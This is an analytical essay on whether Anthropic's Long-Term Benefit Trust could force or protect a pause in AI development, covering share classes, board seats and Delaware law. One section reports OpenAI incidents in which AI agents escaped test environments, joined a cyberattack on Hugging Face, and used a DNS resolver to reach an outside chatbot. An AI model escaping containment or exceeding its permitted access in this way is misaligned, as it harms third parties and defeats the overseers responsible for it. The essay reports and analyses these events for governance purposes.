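# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a way to pause AI development

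## What the Trust is and what a pause would involve

Anthropic is an American AI company, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. In most companies the stockholders elect the directors, but at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through a single special share, the Class T share. The Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no equity in the company.

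The trustees choose directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and other managers decide from day to day what Anthropic trains and sells. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it expected the board rather than the trustees to make the important decisions about advanced AI. So if the trustees believed a model was too dangerous to continue with, they would have to work through the directors and managers to stop it.

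### Why the founders wanted more than a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus for its share sale, lists three things the directors must balance. These are stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, which is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. These duties give the board legal room to give up some profit for the public's sake, for instance by holding back a model that would sell well.

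The public benefit form lets directors consider more than stockholders' interests, but the founders thought this was not enough, and the 2023 announcement explains why. Directors of an ordinary company answer to its stockholders, who can vote them out and sue them, and the company often pays directors in stock. The public benefit form doesn't give the public a vote or a right to sue, so directors have little to fear if they neglect anyone other than the stockholders.

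Anthropic explained the Trust in terms of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who never agreed to a transaction, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over such harms, but the general public usually cannot. Anthropic argued that AI might produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole, and that laws and social norms had not adapted. The Trust was its attempt to fill part of this gap by making most directors answerable to people with no financial stake in the company.

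The Trust is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of managing property for named beneficiaries, as trustees ordinarily do. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), explains that this aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must therefore see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects, but they have no instruction to put safety above everything else.

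Both sides of an argument about a pause could appeal to the same purpose. "Responsible development" fits a halt that lasts until better safeguards are ready, though it would be harder to reconcile with giving up development altogether. A director could oppose even a temporary halt by citing the founders' belief, which Morley and his co-authors report, that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, a company that stops alone loses money and influence over how others build AI.

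According to Morley and colleagues' 2023 description of the trust agreement, the company can enforce it to hold the trustees to their purpose, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public. The parties who could take the trustees to court are therefore largely the ones who would bear the cost of a pause.

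Anthropic wanted the trustees for "extreme events" and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. One example it gave was making sure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, before trying to be first to market. The announcement contains no promise that the Trust could stop a model, but a company that holds a model back until it has finished such tests is already pausing.

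### From 2021 to the stock market listing

The idea for the Trust dates from Anthropic's founding. In 2021, the company wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and searched for suitable trustees. In 2023, at the close of a later funding round, it created the Class T stock and committed to having the Trust elect a majority of the board within four years, starting with one of five directors and rising to three.

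By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four of them, a majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four was empty. The Trust's directors therefore made up only half of the six people then serving.

The November listing preserved the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board. It also created a Class F share, which gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Accounts of the Trust from before the listing, including Anthropic's own from 2023, therefore omit what is now the largest block of votes in the company.

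### Three kinds of pause

A pause here means a deliberate halt that lasts until the company has met a stated condition. It can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, arranges OpenAI's safeguards around much the same stages. By then, OpenAI had paused at all of them within a few months, so its record includes an example of each kind of pause.

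Delaying a release disrupts a company's research less than other kinds of pause, because staff can keep training and using the model. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

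A pause of internal use goes further, since it takes the model away from the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes one such pause. The company had given some employees limited access to a model trained for long tasks, and it paused that access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and gave users more control.

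Halting training is the most costly of the three, and OpenAI did it twice. In July 2026 thousands of its AI agents, models that act on their own with software tools, broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research."

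Even so, the stop was only partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs to study how its models behaved, and it reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. A company can pause its largest run while hundreds of researchers keep working on others, so people can easily disagree about whether it has paused at all.

The second halt began with an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. On September 20 the agent reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to running them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the terms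 for resuming. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do further red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defenses.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, took the escape as a sign that the security improvements made after July had been insufficient. OpenAI restarted training and internal use on October 1, after barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI had both set the condition for resuming and decided when it had been met. Three weeks later, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Their findings suggest that the length of a pause could depend on who decides when to end it, though they don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early.

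OpenAI itself has moved toward a stricter test. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case," the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

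Both escapes happened during training and testing, before OpenAI had offered the models to anyone. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. A body that could only delay a release would have been too late in both July and September.

Some pauses also have to happen too quickly to involve trustees whose main power is choosing directors. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Trustees could matter in the slower decisions that follow, such as whether a company's largest training run should go ahead and what evidence should be required first.

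### Forcing a pause and protecting one

OpenAI's managers chose their own pauses. Anthropic took a different position that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. A trustee who disagreed would have had to force a pause, which means bringing about a halt that management does not want. If Anthropic's managers had stopped as OpenAI's did, and investors had then demanded a restart, the trustees' task would have been to protect the pause, which means helping to keep it in place.

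Forcing a pause would be harder for the trustees than protecting one. They would need directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, while the managers they opposed still ran the company and knew far more about the model. To protect a pause, the trustees might only have to keep sympathetic directors on the board, and the Class T share exists for that purpose.

The co-founders' new voting power widens the difference between a pause the trustees force and one management chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Two of those founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are Anthropic's chief executive and president. If the trustees tried to force a pause, they would therefore face opponents who hold much of the power to override them. If management had chosen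 the pause, the same votes would probably be on the trustees' side.

Managers who take the danger seriously could still resist a pause, because they may sincerely want every developer to stop but refuse to stop first. Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in June 2026, according to Axios, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a sign that the company will not slow down by itself.

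### What the Trust would need

The Trust can force a pause only if the trustees learn of the danger, they are willing to act on it, they can change the company's decision, and nobody overrides them.

Whether the trustees learn of a danger depends partly on their access to information. In 2023 they had a broad right to request information from the company, which could refuse on certain grounds. But trustees have to know something is wrong before they can ask about it, and at first only a few engineers may see a problem in a training run.

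The trustees' willingness to act depends on who they are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which quotes him, also says it is unclear from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model. OpenAI's arrangements are more explicit. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors they elect.

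Anthropic designed the Trust from the start so that it could be overridden. It called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. A decision can also be reversed while the legal powers behind it remain intact. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test a pause. Still, the directors had the authority to remove him, and most of those who did soon lost their board seats.

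## The Class T share and who elects the directors

The Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. They cannot use it to vote on other stockholder matters, and it earns them no money.

### What the share does and does not do

The Trust owns the only share that counts in elections for the Class T seats. Once the trustees have chosen a candidate, they don't have to persuade Amazon, the co-founders or the public, whereas a candidate for an ordinary company's board needs the votes of many stockholders.

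Under Delaware corporate law, when a charter reserves board seats for one class of stock, only that class can vote to remove the directors in those seats without cause, meaning without showing misconduct. The co-founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% of the general vote to remove a Trust-elected director who supports a pause. The trustees could remove one of their directors who opposed it.

The trustees may have less freedom in choosing directors than the Class T share alone would give them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the final prospectus, reports that one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Before the listing, loops noticed that the charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" and implied that the Trust was a party to it. Anthropic had not published the agreement, and loops thought it might require the trustees to appoint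 directors in certain ways.

Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the Trust's Class T stock carried a very small financial claim. The 2026 prospectus gives Class T no economic rights, so the Trust would receive no dividends and no part of the price if another company bought Anthropic. Halting a profitable model could cost other stockholders a great deal without reducing the value of anything the Trust owns.

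A more serious limit is that the trustees can't vote on general matters, which include the election of the remaining directors and, in most cases, the approval of a merger. Suppose Anthropic had paused work on a model and another company offered to buy Anthropic to restart that work. The trustees would have no vote as stockholders, but the directors they elected would vote as board members, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger agreement before stockholders vote on it. No stockholders, including the trustees, vote on whether to train or release a particular model.

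The Class T share has no expiry date. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that the Class T stock would exist forever unless the Trust chose to convert it. The version of the charter that loops read in October 2026 still required the Trust's consent for a conversion, along with large majorities of several other classes. But other documents also govern the Trust, and stockholders may have other ways to change its powers.

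### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic phased in the trustees' power to elect directors. Its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, gives two reasons. A gradual start would let the company correct an untested design. Anthropic also suspected that a young company works best with few parties governing it, and that outside checks become more important as its effects on society grow.

Each increase in the number of directors the Trust could elect, from one of five to three, depended on the date or on how much money Anthropic had raised. The charter set the last increase for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. Investors who put in money before the company reached that total therefore helped bring forward the date when the Trust, rather than the investors and founders, would choose most of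 the board.

Anthropic raised the $6 billion long before the deadline. AI Lab Watch reported that the Trust would be able to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Counting back eight months from November, the board would have found that Anthropic had raised the $6 billion in about March 2024. The Trust thus gained the right to elect a majority about two and a half years earlier than it would have under the deadline alone.

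Holders of voting common stock, including the founders, elected one of the two remaining directors. Investors holding preferred stock, the kind that venture capital funds usually buy, elected the other. Anthropic had created the investors' seat in 2023, at the same time as the Class T stock, so that its funders would always have their own director.

The board later grew to seven. According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, under the charter that Anthropic used as a private company. Compared with the earlier plan for five seats, the Trust and the common stockholders each gained a seat, while the preferred investors stayed at one. The Trust's share of the board fell from 60% to 57%, but its margin matters more. Under both arrangements the Trust has a majority of one, which it loses whenever one of its seats is empty.

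### How long the trustees took to fill their seats

The trustees were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment until May 2024. The new director was Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent. Anthropic said at the same time that another director, Luke Muehlhauser, was leaving to concentrate on his work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

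A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay that had questioned the Trust's independence, found the timing suspicious. The commenter was about 75% confident that the appointment had missed its schedule and that Anthropic was announcing it to head off bad publicity from the essay. The announcement could have come some time after the appointment, but when Kreps stepped down in May 2026 he described his time on the board as "two exciting years," which fits a start in the spring of 2024. That supports the view that the Trust filled the seat late, though it gives little indication of why. AI Lab Watch asked for the reason and did not find one in the charter.

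The Trust took longer to fill its second seat, which it could do from July 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined in May 2025. By then the trustees had been able to elect a majority of the board for six months, but had chosen two of its five directors.

That was still the position in January 2026, when Anthropic announced a new trustee and the Trust's chair credited the Trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, became a director in February, about fifteen months after the Trust's right to a third seat took effect. Anthropic's announcement didn't say who had chosen him. Because the other directors accounted for all the seats that anyone else could fill, loops inferred that the Trust had. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April.

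When Narasimhan joined, the Trust finally had four directors on a board of seven. That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps left in May. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest.

The trustees had not replaced Kreps by October 7, when loops urged them to get on with it. The latest entries on Anthropic's *Announcements* page, up to the start of its investor roadshow on November 10, include no new director. The Trust therefore probably went into the listing with three directors on a board of six, which makes a tied vote possible. (The Trust had an empty place of its own as well. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, but trustees do not sit on the board, so filling that place would not restore the majority.)

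The delays may be innocent, since good directors for a company like Anthropic are hard to find. The company's own board spent a year searching for the first trustees. Anthropic also kept its 2023 promise that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, as the Trust had done so within three. Even so, the trustees took at least two months to fill each of the four seats, and usually far longer. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 lasted eleven days. In a dispute that moved that fast, the existing directors would probably decide the matter before the trustees could recruit anyone new. Removing a director takes less time because the trustees don't need a candidate, but they would have one vote fewer on the board until they found a replacement.

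### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's public offering closed on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and came with a new set of share classes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes. The public can buy only Class A. Class F and Class T consist of one share each, and three of the five classes carry no claim on the company's profits.

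| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other stockholders | General matters, including the directors the Trust does not elect; one vote per share, and 49.9% of the total for the whole class | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, including the directors the Trust does not elect; 50.1% of the total | None |
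| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the Trust's own directors | None |

The Trust used to own 1,000 Class T shares. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic merged them into one through a reverse split. This did not change the Trust's power, because the Trust owned the entire class before and after.

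Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest investors, but they have no general vote because their stock is Class N. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Those figures do not count the extra shares the underwriters later bought. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public offering.

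Five of those seven buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. A long halt in training could lower the value of their shares and reduce Anthropic's need for their products. As stockholders, they could not vote to replace directors who supported the halt. Their supply and financing contracts give them other rights, although Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

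Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to ordinary investors, those investors would gain votes that Amazon never had. The new votes would come out of Class A's combined 49.9%, so they would dilute other Class A holders without changing the co-founders' percentage.

Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares have no general vote, so they give whoever controls the fund no votes in board elections.

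Class E has the narrowest vote. Employees can use it only on limited matters, including changes to the Trust, and cannot use it to elect a director of their own.

### How the co-founders' share works

Most shares carry a fixed number of votes, but the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total. If Class A holders have N votes, the number of Class F votes, F, must satisfy F / (F + N) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × N, or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. When Anthropic issues more Class A stock, the Class F share gains votes in proportion, so no investor can buy enough shares to outvote it.

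The prospectus warns public investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to stockholders, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes. The co-founders also hold Class A stock, about 240 million shares each, and the votes on those shares are in addition to the 50.1%. The seven co-founders' shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company, so their voting power is several times their financial stake.

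The co-founders can also keep control of the general vote while giving away most of their equity. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, and according to Lichtenberg each would still have a say over the Class F share after giving away 98%. The people who control the general vote could therefore have much less money to lose from a pause than they do today. They might then find a pause easier to accept, although some would still be running the company and would have reasons besides money to keep building.

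The co-founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. Suppose that three co-founders want to re-elect a director who defended a pause, three want to replace that director, and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for the replacement, the final result is also 60% to 40%. This weakens the Class F share as protection for a pause, because a pause that divided the co-founders would let investors who might want the work to resume decide three board seats.

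The Class F share can also end if the number of co-founders in the Founder LLC stays below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave first. Class A holders would then hold the entire general vote and elect the three directors the Trust does not choose.

At that point the board becomes staggered, so only some of its directors come up for election in any one year. If the three general seats came up one at a time, an investor would need to win at three annual meetings to fill them all. Delaware law also lets stockholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A staggered board would thus slow investors who wanted to replace directors to end a pause. If the staggering also covered the seats the trustees fill, it might slow the trustees too, and they would then depend more on their separate right to remove directors.

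Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That is plausible, but after the Class F share ended, the Trust would still elect only four directors, as it can now. The other three would no longer be elected by a single bloc of insiders, and public investors would hold the general vote.

### What "controlled company" status changes

Anthropic's stock trades on Nasdaq, whose rules treat a company as "controlled" when one person, group or company has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. The Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to meet that definition, and Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company in its prospectus.

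A controlled company is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules for keeping managers from dominating a board. It doesn't need most of its directors to be independent, which broadly means that they don't work for the company or have close dealings with it. It also doesn't need independent directors to set executives' pay or to select or recommend candidates for the board. It still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

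Because of the exemption, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic's Nominating and Governance Committee to consist of independent directors, so executives could sit on it and help pick candidates for the three general seats. This adds little to the co-founders' power, because they can already decide who wins those seats. If a fully independent committee nominated someone they disliked, they could use the Class F share to vote that person down.

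The exemption makes even less difference to the Trust's four seats. Nasdaq's rules on nominations do not apply where a third party has the legal right to name a director, so they would not cover the trustees' choices even if Anthropic stopped being a controlled company. The committee's one link to the Trust is that existing trustees, who appoint new ones by majority vote, must give it advance notice, according to Zinner. If executives sat on the committee, they would learn about a prospective trustee before the appointment. The rules that Morley and colleagues described in 2023 already required the trustees to consult the chief executive and the directors about such appointments, so this would hardly be new.

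If the Class F share ended and no other holder had a majority, Anthropic would lose its controlled status. Nasdaq would then allow it up to a year to meet the ordinary rules. The committee would need independent members, and its recommendations would carry more weight because no single stockholder could be sure of overruling them.

### Why the two percentages cannot be added together

The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, or 57%. The co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote, which applies to elections where the Class T share has no vote.

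Anthropic's stockholders elect the board through two separate ballots. On the ballot for the Trust's four seats, the Class T share has all the votes and the Class F share has none. On the ballot for the other three seats, the co-founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the votes, Class A stock has 49.9%, and the Trust has none. A majority wins every seat, so the co-founders can fill all three, but they cannot use their votes to help elect a fourth director.

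If the trustees and the co-founders disagreed about a pause, and each side filled its seats with people who shared its view, the Trust's side would have a majority of four directors to three. With Kreps's seat empty, each side would have three.

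## Whether electing directors is enough to force a pause

When Anthropic announced the appointment of former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July 2026, it described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and says the Trust can stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Deciding whether to continue a training run would surely be a matter of management or strategy, so the trustees cannot order a halt themselves.

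They would have to get one through the board. The argument that they could do so has four premises:

1. The Trust can fill a majority of the board's seats.
2. The directors it elects can favor a pause.
3. A majority of the directors can order one.
4. Managers will carry out the order.

Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to favor a pause and clear authority to order one. The practical difficulties are greater than the legal ones, because the Trust loses its majority if one seat is empty and the managers who might oppose a pause run the computers.

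### Filling a majority of the seats

The Trust's right to a majority of the board's seats, currently four of seven, is fairly secure even if the board adds seats. On the prospectus's cover, Anthropic describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members," so if the board grew to nine seats, the Trust would be due at least five. But this right covers seats whether or not anyone fills them, so it does not make up for the vote the Trust lost when Jay Kreps left.

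The fourth seat may also be harder to fill than the others. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) confirms that one of the Trust's seats requires extra approval. The Trust needs all four of its votes to outvote the other three directors. If the people whose approval it needs sided with management, they could reject its candidates for that seat and leave it with only three votes.

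Under Delaware's default rule, when a director elected by one class of stock leaves, the remaining directors elected by that class can choose the successor, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Under that rule, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan could fill Kreps's seat themselves if the trustees were slow to do it.

### What a Trust-elected director may take into account

A director whom the Trust elects has the same legal duties as any other director and cannot simply vote as the trustees wish. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors elected by a special class of stock owe loyalty to the company and all its stockholders, and owe no special duty to that class. A trustee may explain to a director why a training run looks dangerous, but the director has to be persuaded by the reasons.

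In an ordinary company, directors' duty to stockholders could make a costly halt hard to justify. Anthropic's directors have more room because the company is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, a director's decision about how to balance profit with the company's other aims satisfies their duties if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A halt after a model had escaped its test environment would easily meet this standard, but an open-ended halt based on one trustee's hunch might not.

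The same standard protects a director who looks at the same evidence and votes to continue development. So the law allows Trust-elected directors to favor a pause but does little to encourage one.

Directors must also inform themselves before they decide, which affects how fast they can act. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court faulted the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting with barely any documents to study. Directors asked to stop Anthropic's largest training run would want to see test results, question the engineers and hear management's reply. Much of that evidence would come from managers who might oppose the pause.

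The trustees have some leverage over a hesitant director because they can remove any of the four directors they elect without giving a reason. A director who wants to stay will at least listen to them. But threatening directors is a poor way to get a considered vote, and a director who voted for a halt only to keep the seat would breach the duties just described. The trustees can influence the board more dependably by choosing directors who already take such risks seriously.

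### The board's authority to halt work

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Boards delegate most decisions to executives because directors meet only occasionally, but they can take those decisions back. A board that has left training schedules to the chief executive for years can still vote to halt a training run, cut off staff access to a model or withhold a release.

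The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for Anthropic to defer to its board on the release of a dangerous model. The directors can act without one because section 141(a) already gives them the authority. But managers can start a training run or release a model before the directors know there is anything to decide, unless a rule requires such decisions to go to the board first.

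*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written before the listing, argues that a board's power to fire a chief executive does not extend to delaying the next training run, unless the board answers to something other than the share price. Firing a chief executive does not by itself stop a training run, but directors can vote on the run directly. Anthropic's board also fits the essay's exception, at least on paper, because people without shares in the company elect most of its directors.

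A charter or a contract can require more than a simple majority for certain decisions, and Anthropic's charter once did. loops notes that earlier versions required the approval of either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the directors for matters listed in a confidential agreement. The Trust's three seats on the five-seat board of that time came to 60%, and four seats out of seven come to 57%, so both fall short of that threshold. If the confidential list included dismissing the chief executive or halting a major project, the Trust's directors could not have done it without another director's support.

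By September 2026 the charter no longer contained that rule, which removed a serious obstacle. Other agreements could still contain a similar rule, because since 2024 Delaware has expressly allowed companies to promise stockholders that they will seek approval before taking specified actions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement among the documents filed with Anthropic's prospectus. Four votes out of seven are enough to order a pause if neither the charter nor such an agreement requires more.

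### Three cases on a board of seven

In October 2026, the directors who did not hold the Trust's seats were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected. The table assumes that when the chief executive objects to a pause, the other two vote with him.

| Situation | For a pause | Against | Result |
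| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chief executive and all four Trust-elected directors want a pause | 5 or more | 2 or fewer | The board orders it |
| The chief executive objects, and all four Trust-elected directors want a pause | 4 | 3 | The board orders it |
| The chief executive objects, and one of the Trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | Tie, so no order |
| The chief executive objects, and one Trust-elected director agrees with him | 3 | 4 | The board rejects it |

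If the chief executive agrees to a pause, the Trust isn't needed to start it. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published framework that links its safeguards to what its models can do, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on most risk assessments and the resulting plans. They could stop a training run on their own authority. A board vote would make the pause firmer if the directors also required management to return to the board before restarting.

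The Trust's majority on the board could even work against a pause. If the chief executive paused development, four directors who thought this was too cautious could order the work to resume. To keep the pause going, the trustees would then have to remove directors they had chosen.

**If the chief executive objects and the four directors are united**, the four win by four votes to three. By default, Delaware requires a majority of the whole board to attend for a vote to count, so the other three could not block the decision by staying away. The four could not decide by email, however, because a Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents.

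They would also have no votes to spare. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, four of its six directors supported the decision. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, publicly regretted it three days later and joined the employees calling for Altman's return. If one director at Anthropic changed their mind in the same way, a vote of four to three for a pause would become four to three against.

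**The four directors are divided, or one is missing.** A dissenting director is worse for the trustees than an empty seat, because the dissenter votes against the pause. The trustees could remove the dissenter immediately, but that would only turn a defeat into a tie. To win, they would need a replacement who was ready to serve and who, once informed, agreed with the other three.

With one of the board's seven seats empty, the Trust's three directors are one short of the default quorum, so opponents could prevent a vote on a pause by not attending. The three would need at least one of the other directors to attend and vote with them. Razavi, who doesn't work for Anthropic, might be the most likely to do so, but the co-founders' votes now largely decide who holds that seat.

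The Trust's directors cannot force a pause without support from other directors, unless the Trust has filled Kreps's seat since the listing.

### Who breaks a tie

Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. loops pointed out this rule when discussing the Trust's empty seat. If three directors voted for a pause and three against, the chief executive could cast a second vote and defeat the pause four to three.

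The September tie-break rule matters less for forcing a pause, because a proposal to pause would fail on a tied vote anyway. It matters more when managers need the board to approve something, such as a large computing contract for the next model. Without a tie-break, three Trust-elected directors could block the contract and slow development without winning a vote. The rule removed that power whenever one of their seats was empty, because the chief executive could cast a second vote to approve the contract.

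The exception for conflicts of interest would probably not help the Trust much. Dario Amodei owns a great deal of Anthropic stock and would lose money if a pause reduced its value, but Delaware law generally doesn't treat owning a company's stock as a conflict by itself. He would have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, so he couldn't cast a second vote. But he could still cast his ordinary one, and a 3–3 tie would leave him in his job.

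It is unclear whether the tie-break rule still applies after the listing. Anthropic had to amend its charter again to create the co-founders' Class F share, and loops had expected the new amendment to be much more significant than September's. The prospectus's cover sets out how each class of stock votes but doesn't mention ties among directors, so it doesn't show whether the rule remains. If the board splits three to three on halting a training run or approving a new commitment, the chief executive decides if the rule still applies, and otherwise the measure fails.

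Once the Trust had four votes, the September rule would favor it in one way. The tie-break belonged to the office of chief executive, so Amodei would lose it if the board dismissed him. If the board then gave the job to one of the Trust's four directors, even temporarily, that person would get the extra vote.

### Whether managers would carry out the order

Anthropic's executives must follow an order from the board, and the directors can dismiss an executive who defies it. But the directors cannot stop a training run themselves. Their order has to go through the managers who argued against it to reach the engineers who control the computers.

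Anthropic's managers are probably more likely to dispute what a pause order covers than to defy it openly. OpenAI kept smaller runs going during its first training halt, and Anthropic's managers could likewise obey an order to "pause training" by stopping one run and moving its researchers to another that was nearly as large. They might ask to continue until the system next saves its progress, or describe further training as safety testing. Some of these requests would be reasonable, but directors would struggle to tell which without technical help.

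A useful order would therefore specify which runs it covers, whether staff may keep using the model, and what evidence would allow the work to resume. Sharma recommends that AI companies settle such questions in advance, along with who may override a pause. Anyone who overrides one should record the reasons before the release. Sharma also wants companies to decide beforehand what happens when managers bypass a safeguard, starting with a prompt report to the responsible board committee. Without rules like these, directors would have to work out the terms of a pause during the dispute over whether to have one.

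Directors can check whether managers have complied. Delaware law gives each director the right to examine company records for purposes reasonably related to the role, which should include logs of how the company is using its computers. The trustees do not have this right because they are not directors.

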